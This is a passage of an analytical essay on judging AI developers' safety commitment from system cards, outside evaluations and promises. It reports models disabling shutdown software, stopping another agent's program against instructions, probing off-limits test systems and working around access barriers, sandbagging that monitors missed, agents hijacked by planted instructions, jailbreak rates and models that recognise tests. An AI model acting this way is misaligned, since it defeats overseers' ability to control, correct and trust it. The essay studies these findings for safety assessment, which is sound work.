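DeepSeek mostly tested R1 for content safety. The company ran public and in-house benchmarks, compared R1's safety across languages, and tried to jailbreak it. It rated R1 without the separate risk-control system "moderately safe," about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek also warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that stronger reasoning made such plans more practical.

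Tests like these measure how often a model gives an answer it shouldn't. They reveal little about how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals, which dangerous-capability evaluations measure. A model's refusals to help grow a pathogen hardly matter unless it could help a novice do so, in which case a great deal depends on the safeguards.

Loss-of-control evaluations test for harmful behavior that nobody asked the model for, such as deceiving its users, resisting shutdown or going beyond its permissions. Tests of automated AI research belong in this category too, because a model that can replace a developer's researchers could speed up AI development beyond what people can supervise.

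A developer can also assess the risks of using a model inside the company, where staff may give it access to code and computing power before its public release. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, loss of control and internal use are directly relevant to frontier safety because they examine ways a model could cause severe harm, while content-safety tests mostly concern product quality.

The same benchmark can be used to evaluate safety or to promote a model. DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash's score on CyberGym, which measures a dangerous capability, as a selling point. To turn the score into a safety evaluation, DeepSeek would have had to explain what score would worry it and what it would do if a model reached that score.

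### What separates a serious evaluation from a token one

Elicitation matters most, because a test can show only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, which is 38 correct answers and well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its warning level. But it refused or sidestepped 16 of the questions. Its score is 90% if those count as correct, and 86% (38 out of 44) if they are left out. A developer that published only the first figure could truthfully report a reassuring result even though refusals had hidden some of the model's knowledge.

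A better method is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version trained not to refuse. Even then, the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and hide it, its monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. This weakens any conclusion that rests on a low score, though it doesn't mean Astra held back on its own initiative.

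A score also needs a baseline. Astra got 55.78% on a set of virology problems, more than twice the 22.1% that 36 virologists averaged. Without the virologists' average, a reader could mistake Astra's score for a mediocre one. Comparing a model with its predecessor is cheaper than testing experts, but it can hide gradual change. If each of five releases is 10% better than the last, the fifth is 61% better than the model the developer started from, though no single comparison shows a large jump.

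The developer should set its threshold before it sees the result. Otherwise, it can always find a reason to accept the result. This is hard to check because developers revise their tests as models improve. OpenAI introduced three new biological tests in the Astra card and described their thresholds as preliminary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, and the company judged Opus 5.5 in both areas a month later. There may be good reasons for all of these changes, but an assessor can compare the old and new wording and ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

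A threshold matters only if crossing it has consequences. The timing of the tests also matters. DeepSeek released R1's parameters in January 2025, eight months before *Nature* published the safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some of them earlier, but outsiders had no chance to object before anyone could download the model. OpenAI and Anthropic published their system cards on the day of release, which is better but still leaves outsiders no time to respond before release.

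Outside review varies in strength. *Nature*'s referees could question DeepSeek's methods, which is different from testing the model. OpenAI gave several outside groups access to Astra before release, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and Frontier Design among its outside testers. The length of access also matters, and Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

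Finally, an assessor should look for unflattering results, which count for most when the developer puts them where people will read them.

### Biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant capability levels. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI used four tests for the High level, basing three of the thresholds on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile and the fourth on the experts' most common answers.

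| Test of biological knowledge | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and the company treated it as High. It missed the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical, in which it had to predict the results of biological experiments. OpenAI also ran three of these tests on a helpful-only version, which did slightly better than the ordinary model on two and slightly worse on the third.

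These four results are less solid than the expert comparisons. OpenAI had previously used a different set of tests and explained why it was dropping one of them. In that test, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one was correct. Some versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test's software. The final Astra scored zero, although picking one candidate at random would presumably be right a fifth of the time, so its score is poor evidence of biological weakness. OpenAI deserves credit for explaining the flaw, but the flaw also shows that a result "below the threshold" can mean little when the test is new.

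Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making existing chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones. It bases this mainly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a more restricted model released three weeks earlier. Anthropic found that the two differed only modestly, and that Opus 5.5 had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is a reasonable way to judge a closely related model, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5.

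Anthropic then gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations can apply for wider access if the safeguards hinder their biological research.

The cyber results had larger consequences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with up to 64 AI subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some usual protections, so they asked for an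 attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. It could have disputed that classification, because two systems are hardly "many", and Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Choosing the stricter reading is evidence of commitment, especially as the decision was expensive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing and at first limited the model to selected organisations.

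The restrictions also made the product worse for some legitimate customers. OpenAI tested whether Astra would write a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw was real. The model completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard settings and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. A Critical rating, however, is also publicity for a powerful model, so the delay and the restrictions are better evidence of commitment to safety than the rating is.

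Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from the tests its Responsible Scaling Policy covers. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The company temporarily widened its margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Customers who pay for the newest model but get an older one for security work have some reason to complain, so this approach also had a drawback for Anthropic.

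### Loss of control and automated research

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, the company built a test for similar behavior. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier route to the answer in a part of the test system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden part in 55.4% of attempts, while its successor, Astra, never did. In another test, models met barriers such as a refusal of access. Sol looked for a way around them 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra.

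OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. By the same square-root rule as for counts of papers, chance would typically produce a difference of about ten, so a gap of 39 is unlikely to be luck.

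However, Astra's reasoning mentioned a suspected test in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found a similar improvement when it compared only the tasks in which neither model had voiced a suspicion. This is some evidence that the improvement didn't depend on spotting tests, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced such suspicions in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on the effort setting, and considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

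A result of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. An agent that carries out a million tasks at that rate would fail 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the test, which is often the weaker assumption. OpenAI revised the card six days after release to stress that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra will respect limits elsewhere.

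Anthropic runs an automated audit that puts its models through thousands of simulated situations, and it says Opus 5.5 has the best results so far. But its stated view of the risk seems less favourable than it was in July. That month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a rating of "very low" for the alignment risk of the company's most capable general-access model. The Opus 5.5 card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", in line with the August Risk Report. The change may be smaller than it looks, because neither rating corresponds to a number, and the first described one model while the second is an overall assessment. Still, a company that only wanted to look good would probably have kept "very low".

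OpenAI and Anthropic measure automated AI research differently. OpenAI relies on tasks. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours to days to fix, a result OpenAI placed below its threshold for High. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own development for a sustained period, and says its internal measures don't show this. It also says Opus 5.5 is still far from replacing its scientists and engineers.

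The doubling test is closer to what matters, because a model can be excellent at fixing bugs without making research much faster. But the test gives a late warning. If AI doubles a company's pace in March, the company may not be able to call the change "sustained" until the summer. Only the company has the data, whereas an outsider could in principle check a set of tasks. Task tests become less useful, though, as models reach the top of the scale. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated in this way and that the company was "going on vibes". If he is right, the length of that part of the report doesn't show how strong its evidence is.

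### Risks before release

Most system cards describe a model at public release, which is too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company before then. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it encrypted the model's stored versions, monitored all work in which the model used tools, required the model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. These steps are burdensome, but OpenAI had just had a very public accident, and a purely commercial company would also want to prevent another.

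Anthropic argues in its Risk Report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from external use, and it describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. The date of that review is better evidence of commitment than the date of the system card, because a developer that runs its alignment tests just before launch may already have been using the model on the company's code for weeks.

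### The three documents side by side

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks tested | Biology, chemistry, cyber, loss of control, AI research | Biology, chemistry, cyber, loss of control, AI research | Mainly content safety and jailbreaks |
| Elicitation | Adjustment for refusals; helpful-only models; parallel agents | Helpful-only model in at least one test | Jailbreak attempts |
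| Baseline | Human experts and earlier models | Earlier Claude models and the company's own researchers | Other developers' models |
| Threshold | Numbers for biology; written definition for cyber | Written definitions for weapons; doubled pace for AI research | None |
| What followed | Slower, staged release; cyber limits; more monitoring | Expanded biological safeguards; most cyber tasks sent to an older model | Parameters already public |
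| Publication | Day of release | Day of release | Eight months after release |
| Outside review before publication | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | METR, Frontier Design | Journal referees |
| Unfavourable result | Reasoning harder to monitor | Lowest refusal rate on malicious agent tasks | Only moderately safe without a separate system |

Developers differ in how prominently they report unfavourable results. In Anthropic's agent tests, which left out the safeguards that customers' requests normally pass through, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model. Anthropic reported this in the executive summary, but its announcement of the model led with the best audit score so far. OpenAI's one-page *Safety overview* (2026) lists, as the fifth of seven points, that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI also published the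 UK AI Security Institute's finding that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated cyber tests. People who read only each company's shortest account would have learned of a serious weakness from OpenAI and mostly of strengths from Anthropic.

Some of this work is also compulsory. Anthropic says its tests follow both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", whose name suggests that laws now require part of what the company used to do voluntarily. An assessor should give most weight to work that goes beyond what the law requires. Possible examples are the wider jailbreak margin and the computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its customers' agents.

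### Tests that a developer ran but did not publish

DeepSeek's column would look different if the unnamed source in Chow's report is right about the company's private tests for frontier risks. The R1 paper doesn't contradict that claim, because it covers only what DeepSeek chose to submit.

How much should the claim change an assessor's mind? Suppose that 90% of committed developers and 30% of uncommitted ones run such tests in private. (All the numbers here are invented.) Certain knowledge that a developer had run them would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 25% probability of commitment to 50%. But an anonymous claim isn't certain knowledge. If such a claim would surface 60% of the time when the tests took place and 20% of the time when they didn't, the ratio is

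$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.56}{0.32} = 1.75$$

and the probability rises only to 37%. The claim is worth something, but less than a published test with a bad result in it.

Private testing is also weaker evidence because outsiders can't see whether the results changed anything. A company might test a model for cyberattack skills, find that it has many, and release the parameters anyway. It might also run one weak test and stop. A reassuring result would have been good publicity for DeepSeek, so its silence could mean that the results weren't reassuring. It could equally mean that the company saw no benefit in raising the subject with the Chinese government or the foreign press.

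American developers also omit some test results from what they publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi criticised Google for repeatedly describing a test of Gemini 3 Pro as informative without giving the results. He found several similar cases in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. Such statements show that the developer ran a test, which is more than DeepSeek has confirmed about frontier risks, but they don't let readers judge the outcome.

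Developers have good reasons to hold back some details. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards because parts of it could help attackers, and it withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into. It still published the thresholds, the scores and the decision. Other developers worried about giving away dangerous information can do the same, so that worry doesn't explain complete silence, though political pressure might.

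### Large staffs and long reports

One could object that this approach rewards companies for being rich. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire biologists and good writers and pay outside testers. A small developer that cares as much about safety would produce a thin report and look indifferent. Length also impresses readers more than it should. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model stingy after reading Anthropic's much longer ones, but a card can be longer just because it contains more content-safety tests. The Astra card, for example, has sections on medical advice and factual errors, which have little to do with severe risks.

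The objection is right about length, but most of the questions above have short answers. A developer can state on one page what it tested, what score would have stopped the release, what the model scored and what the developer did next. Writing that page takes almost no staff. Delaying or restricting a product costs more, but a small company can be just as willing to do it as a large one.

Human baselines cost money to collect, but developers can share them. OpenAI took its virology threshold from scores that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had already collected from virologists. Several of OpenAI's cyber tests are public benchmarks. A company that can train a frontier model can afford to run those and publish the results. DeepSeek's score on CyberGym, a demanding benchmark, shows that the company can run such tests when it wants to.

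Judging developers by their safety evaluations is still somewhat unfair to small ones, which probably can't spare a team to attack their own models for weeks or build new biological tests from unpublished experiments. A developer's effort needs to be judged against its resources. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single chip for 23 years. That would be an enormous sacrifice for a university group, but it is a small part of OpenAI's computing budget. It counts for less as evidence of commitment than the weeks in which OpenAI could have sold Astra but didn't.

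## Checking the developer's claims against outsiders' tests

A developer that publishes its own evaluations decides which results to leave out. Outsiders can run the missing tests, and they sometimes reach a different conclusion. In its technical report on V4 Pro, DeepSeek presented the model as roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, ran benchmarks it had chosen in advance and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

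On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 5 percentage points below Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the gap was 16 points. A developer can report the public benchmarks that suit its model, or train on material that resembles them, but it can't do either with a test it has never seen.

Those tests measured capability, but developers often publish nothing about safety that outsiders can check. Z.ai, for example, reported no results for its GLM-5.2 model on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three.

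An outside test measures a developer's model directly but gives only indirect evidence of its commitment, which concerns what the developer gave up to make the model safe. A company that spends a lot on safety training but does it badly can score lower than one that spends very little and copies a published method. The score also depends on which version of the model the testers used and whether the developer's filters were running.

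### Safeguards against misuse

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

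DeepSeek rated the original R1 about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That doesn't directly contradict CAISI's result, because the American models CAISI tested included the much newer GPT-5. But a reader who knew only DeepSeek's comparison would have had little idea how far its models' safeguards were behind the best of the time.

By July 2026 the results for Chinese models were more mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. These results support Z.ai's earlier statement to the Future of Life Institute that its safety staff work on jailbreaks. An assessor who relied on the number of safety papers Z.ai had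 published, which was zero, would have missed that work.

GLM-5.2 did worse where a refusal could cost Z.ai business. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A company that sells agents has to stop strangers from hijacking them, so strong resistance to hijacking is weak evidence of commitment. Z.ai's results look more like good product security than a large sacrifice for frontier safety.

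CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model came out, shortly before Moonshot planned to release its parameters. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated company network with no active defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of its models by October, and the institutes could repeat the test on a later Kimi model to see how well the curb worked.

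Concordia AI covers more developers but examines each less closely. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, tracks models from 15 developers for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area and combines them into a risk index. In the first report, the highest index recorded to date had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for the GPT and Claude families had stayed low. Those for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had risen early and then fallen in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the index for xAI's Grok had risen sharply in loss of control.

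It is hard to judge a developer's effort from an index that includes capability, because the index can rise when the model improves and safety work does not. A simplified index might multiply a model's capability by the share of dangerous requests it answers. If capability goes from 40 to 60 and the share stays at 30%, the index rises from 12 to 18, though the safeguards are no worse. The developer would have to cut the share to 20% to bring the index back to 12. The safety score is therefore a better sign of investment in safety.

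Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026. In August it announced in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That is a serious warning for the public, but someone judging a developer's commitment would first want to know how much of the rise came from greater capability and whether the new version scores older models the same way.

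### Tests for loss of control

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. It ran 34 evaluations to see whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times reports that in 39% of the tests that warned the model of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to switch it off. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

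The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that V4.1 Flash usually follows an instruction about shutdown but often prioritizes finishing its task without one. DeepSeek or a customer could easily add the instruction to a system prompt, which makes the 39% less alarming, although 2% is still one run in fifty. A developer worried about loss of control would want the model to accept shutdown by default, since some operators will forget the instruction.

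Another of Fangcun's results is harder to excuse. During a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program. A better system prompt would probably not have helped, because the model already had that instruction. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution" in some conditions.

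How much these findings count against DeepSeek depends on how other developers' models behave in the same scenarios. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the evaluation was meant to draw attention to problems common to large models, not ones specific to DeepSeek. If models from committed and uncommitted developers disable their shutdown software equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the 39% figure is not evidence either way about DeepSeek's commitment, even if the behaviour is worrying.

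Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found a similar imbalance across the industry, with misuse safeguards improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Commercial incentives could explain this, because a chatbot that helps a criminal causes a scandal straight away, while customers may never notice that an agent would resist being switched off.

### Results without names

The Chinese state think tank CAICT tests models from several companies at once. In July 2025 it released security test results for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

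CAICT anonymises most of its results, which makes them nearly useless for judging a particular company. If the two high-risk models were a random pair from the 15 tested, there would be an 86% chance that Alibaba made at least one of them, because it had the most models in the test.

For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Registering could be evidence of commitment if a company risked a bad result under its own name, but if CAICT names only the companies that pass, a company risks little by registering and gets good publicity.

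CAICT's benchmark now includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the test categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. A Chinese company could therefore pass every available CAICT test before anyone had examined its models for some of the most severe risks. AI Safety in China reports that the year's first results dealt with agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

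### What could explain a bad score

A bad score fits several explanations besides a lack of investment, and each predicts that the score will respond to a different change.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The developer invests little in safety | Successive models from one developer, before and after a known change in its safety spending |
| Its staff lack the skill | Developers with similar technical ability and similar safety spending |
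| The testers ran the model without the service's filters | The same model, downloaded and through the developer's service |
| The test used a language in which safety training was thin | The same requests in several languages |
| The model is older than its rivals | Models released at about the same time |

CAISI's results depend heavily on whether a model was tested with filters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, while the American models in the safeguard tests kept the filters the public encounters. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models locally in 2025.

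Suppose 20% of committed developers and 60% of uncommitted ones would get a bad score with their filters running (the numbers are invented). A bad score then has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers a 25% probability of commitment to 10%. Without the filters, more developers of both kinds would do badly. If the figures were then 40% and 70%, a bad score would lower the probability only to 16%.

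However, a developer that releases a model's parameters knows that people will run it without filters. If it put all its safety work into its own service and then released an unprotected model, the unfiltered score reflects that decision. Open weights also don't fully excuse a low score, since Concordia AI's first report found that open-weight and proprietary models had generally similar safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models did notably worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models CAISI tested in 2025, was also open-weight, so its result would have been a fairer comparison for DeepSeek than the American average in NIST's summary.

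A model's score can depend heavily on the language of the test. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. This test covered political content, so it doesn't show that refusals of dangerous requests vary as much. But Chinese developers have to satisfy regulators who test in Chinese, so an evaluator who tests only in English may miss some of their safety training.

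Model age explains less of DeepSeek's 2025 result than one might expect. CAISI found R1-0528, from May, more secure than V3.1, from August, so DeepSeek's safeguards had evidently not improved steadily with each release. A result can also become obsolete with age. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, and The Next Web reported that by September DeepSeek was moving its V4 Pro customers to V4.1 Flash.

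Skill is the hardest cause to separate from investment, because a company that wants better safety staff can try to hire them. The most useful comparison in CAISI's work is between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are Chinese open-weight models released within a few months of each other, and their scores differed by only about two points on SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench and a test of graduate-level science. CAISI ran both without extra filters and found GLM-5.2 apparently more robust. Neither open weights nor weaker general engineering can easily explain the difference, so it may well reflect how much each company cared about jailbreaks and hijacking. But Z.ai could also have had a better idea or a more talented safety engineer.

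### Following one developer over time

Comparing successive models from one developer holds more of the background constant, since the company, its government and often its release policy stay the same. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail, potentially dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut the model down. If Fangcun ran every version through the same service with the same prompts, then neither the prompts' language nor filters on the tester's side can explain the improvement. More investment in safety is then a plausible explanation, but so are greater general ability and new filters in DeepSeek's service. Testers could check for new filters by running the same tests on downloaded copies of each version.

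CAISI's 2025 result and Fangcun's 2026 result should not go on the same trend line. CAISI tested downloaded models, mostly for misuse, while Fangcun tested DeepSeek's online service, mostly for unwanted behaviour by agents. A model could improve greatly on one set of tests and get worse on the other.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation of twelve models working as agents, scored Z.ai's GLM-5 at 64.7 overall and GLM-4.7-Flash at 37.9. The researchers concluded that agent security depends heavily on each model's fine-tuning, not only on its size or family. That conclusion is reasonable, but these two models are a poor test of it because "Flash" usually means a smaller, cheaper model. Comparing GLM-5 with its full-size predecessor would give better evidence of a change in Z.ai's safety work.

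*AgentCanary* also found that a model's awareness of a risk often didn't match the safety of the outcome. An agent may cause no harm because it recognised an attack, or because it wasn't competent enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the second case, its successor may look less safe simply because it is more competent. An assessor following a developer over time should therefore look at task success alongside safety.

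Concordia AI's separate scores for capability and safety help with this problem. The fall in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's misuse indices is a moderately good sign if their models were meanwhile becoming more capable, because the safeguards must then have improved faster than the models' dangerous abilities. It is weaker evidence if the fall came from releasing smaller models, or if the developers had trained on the public benchmarks behind the index.

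### Models that recognise a test

Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to know that it was being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers tasks from conversation to controlling robots, measured this for the same model. The model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 255 of 660 hazardous episodes and 204 of 660 harmless ones, so danger was not the only clue. Among the six groups of hazardous tasks, the rate ranged from 9% to 61%.

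A little algebra shows how much this could distort a result. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $m_s$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $m_u$ its rate in the others. The rate that the evaluator observes is

$$m_{\text{test}} = a\,m_s + (1-a)\,m_u$$

Suppose V4.1 Flash suspected a test as often in Fangcun's shutdown scenarios as in *SayDo*'s hazardous episodes, and never disabled the shutdown software when it suspected one. When it didn't suspect a test, it would then have disabled the software at a rate of $m_{\text{test}}/(1-a)$, where $m_{\text{test}}$ is the rate measured across all of Fangcun's runs and $a$ is the share of runs in which it suspected a test. That rate is 64% after a bare warning and 3.3% after an instruction to allow shutdown. It would disable the software at the same rates in real use if it never suspected a test there.

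A model that takes a scenario for fiction may instead behave worse, because nothing seems to be at stake. Evaluators can check which effect is larger by looking separately at the runs in which the model voices no suspicion, as OpenAI did for Astra. They can't do this well if the developer hides the model's reasoning. A good score from a suspicious model therefore deserves less credit than the same score from one that seems to believe the scenario.

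### The evaluators' interests

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". An opinion article in Just Security cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models to argue for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". This political context could influence which models CAISI tests, which American models it compares them with and which results it puts first, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

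CAISI has also published results that don't suit that agenda. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. An assessor can put somewhat more trust in findings that an evaluator had a reason to play down. Fangcun's criticism of a leading Chinese developer deserves some of that extra trust.

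Fangcun has a commercial interest, though. Li told Global Times that the growth of the industry increases the need for third-party testers such as his company. Alarming results may help it find customers, but very harsh ones could alienate Chinese developers it might want to work with. Fangcun says that DeepSeek gave it no funding, free computing resources or special access, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which assesses frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has a different problem because it also develops models.

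American developers choose many of their own outside testers, and the Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that external reviews were "far from independent". Agreement between evaluators with opposing interests is more convincing. In 2025 CAISI, a US government body, found DeepSeek's models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, and CAICT, a Chinese government institute, reported that attacks had tripled the rate of harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model. Neither body had an obvious reason to support the other's conclusion.

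### What testers can get access to

Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model only through the public API, which any customer can use. This shows what customers get, but not whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. The developer can also change the system during testing. Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, and the version named in its results came out on 17 October, so the dates alone don't show which version produced each result.

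When testers can download a model's parameters, they can keep using the same version and examine the model's internal workings, but for closed models they depend on the developer. In the capability tests for its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the companies' system-level filters switched off, presumably with their help. Giving a government tester such access is modest evidence of commitment, because the tester may find something embarrassing.

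Outsiders may find more faults in open-weight models than in closed ones, even if both have just as many, because they have freer access to open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Z.ai for months and publish the results without asking permission. The same person can test a closed American model only through its public service, where the company can block an account that sends too many dangerous requests.

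## Checking promises against what the developer did

Outside tests show how well a developer's safeguards work, but a score can depend on many things besides how much the developer cares. Promises test commitment more directly when keeping them is expensive, as when a company gives up revenue by delaying a profitable model because it said it would.

A reader can check a developer's promises by keeping a dated list that records each promise in its original wording, the event that tested it and what the developer then did. The wording should come from an archived copy, because companies revise their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that without a change log, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. Every company it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often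 because the company used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" is hardly worth listing, since no event could show that a company had broken it.

People often leave out the event. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that crosses some threshold, and a year later it hasn't broken the promise. Perhaps no model came near the threshold. Let $t$ be the probability that something tested the promise during the year, and let $k_c$ and $k_u$ be the probabilities that a committed and an uncommitted developer would keep it under test. An unbroken promise then has

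$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1 - t + t\,k_c}{1 - t + t\,k_u}$$

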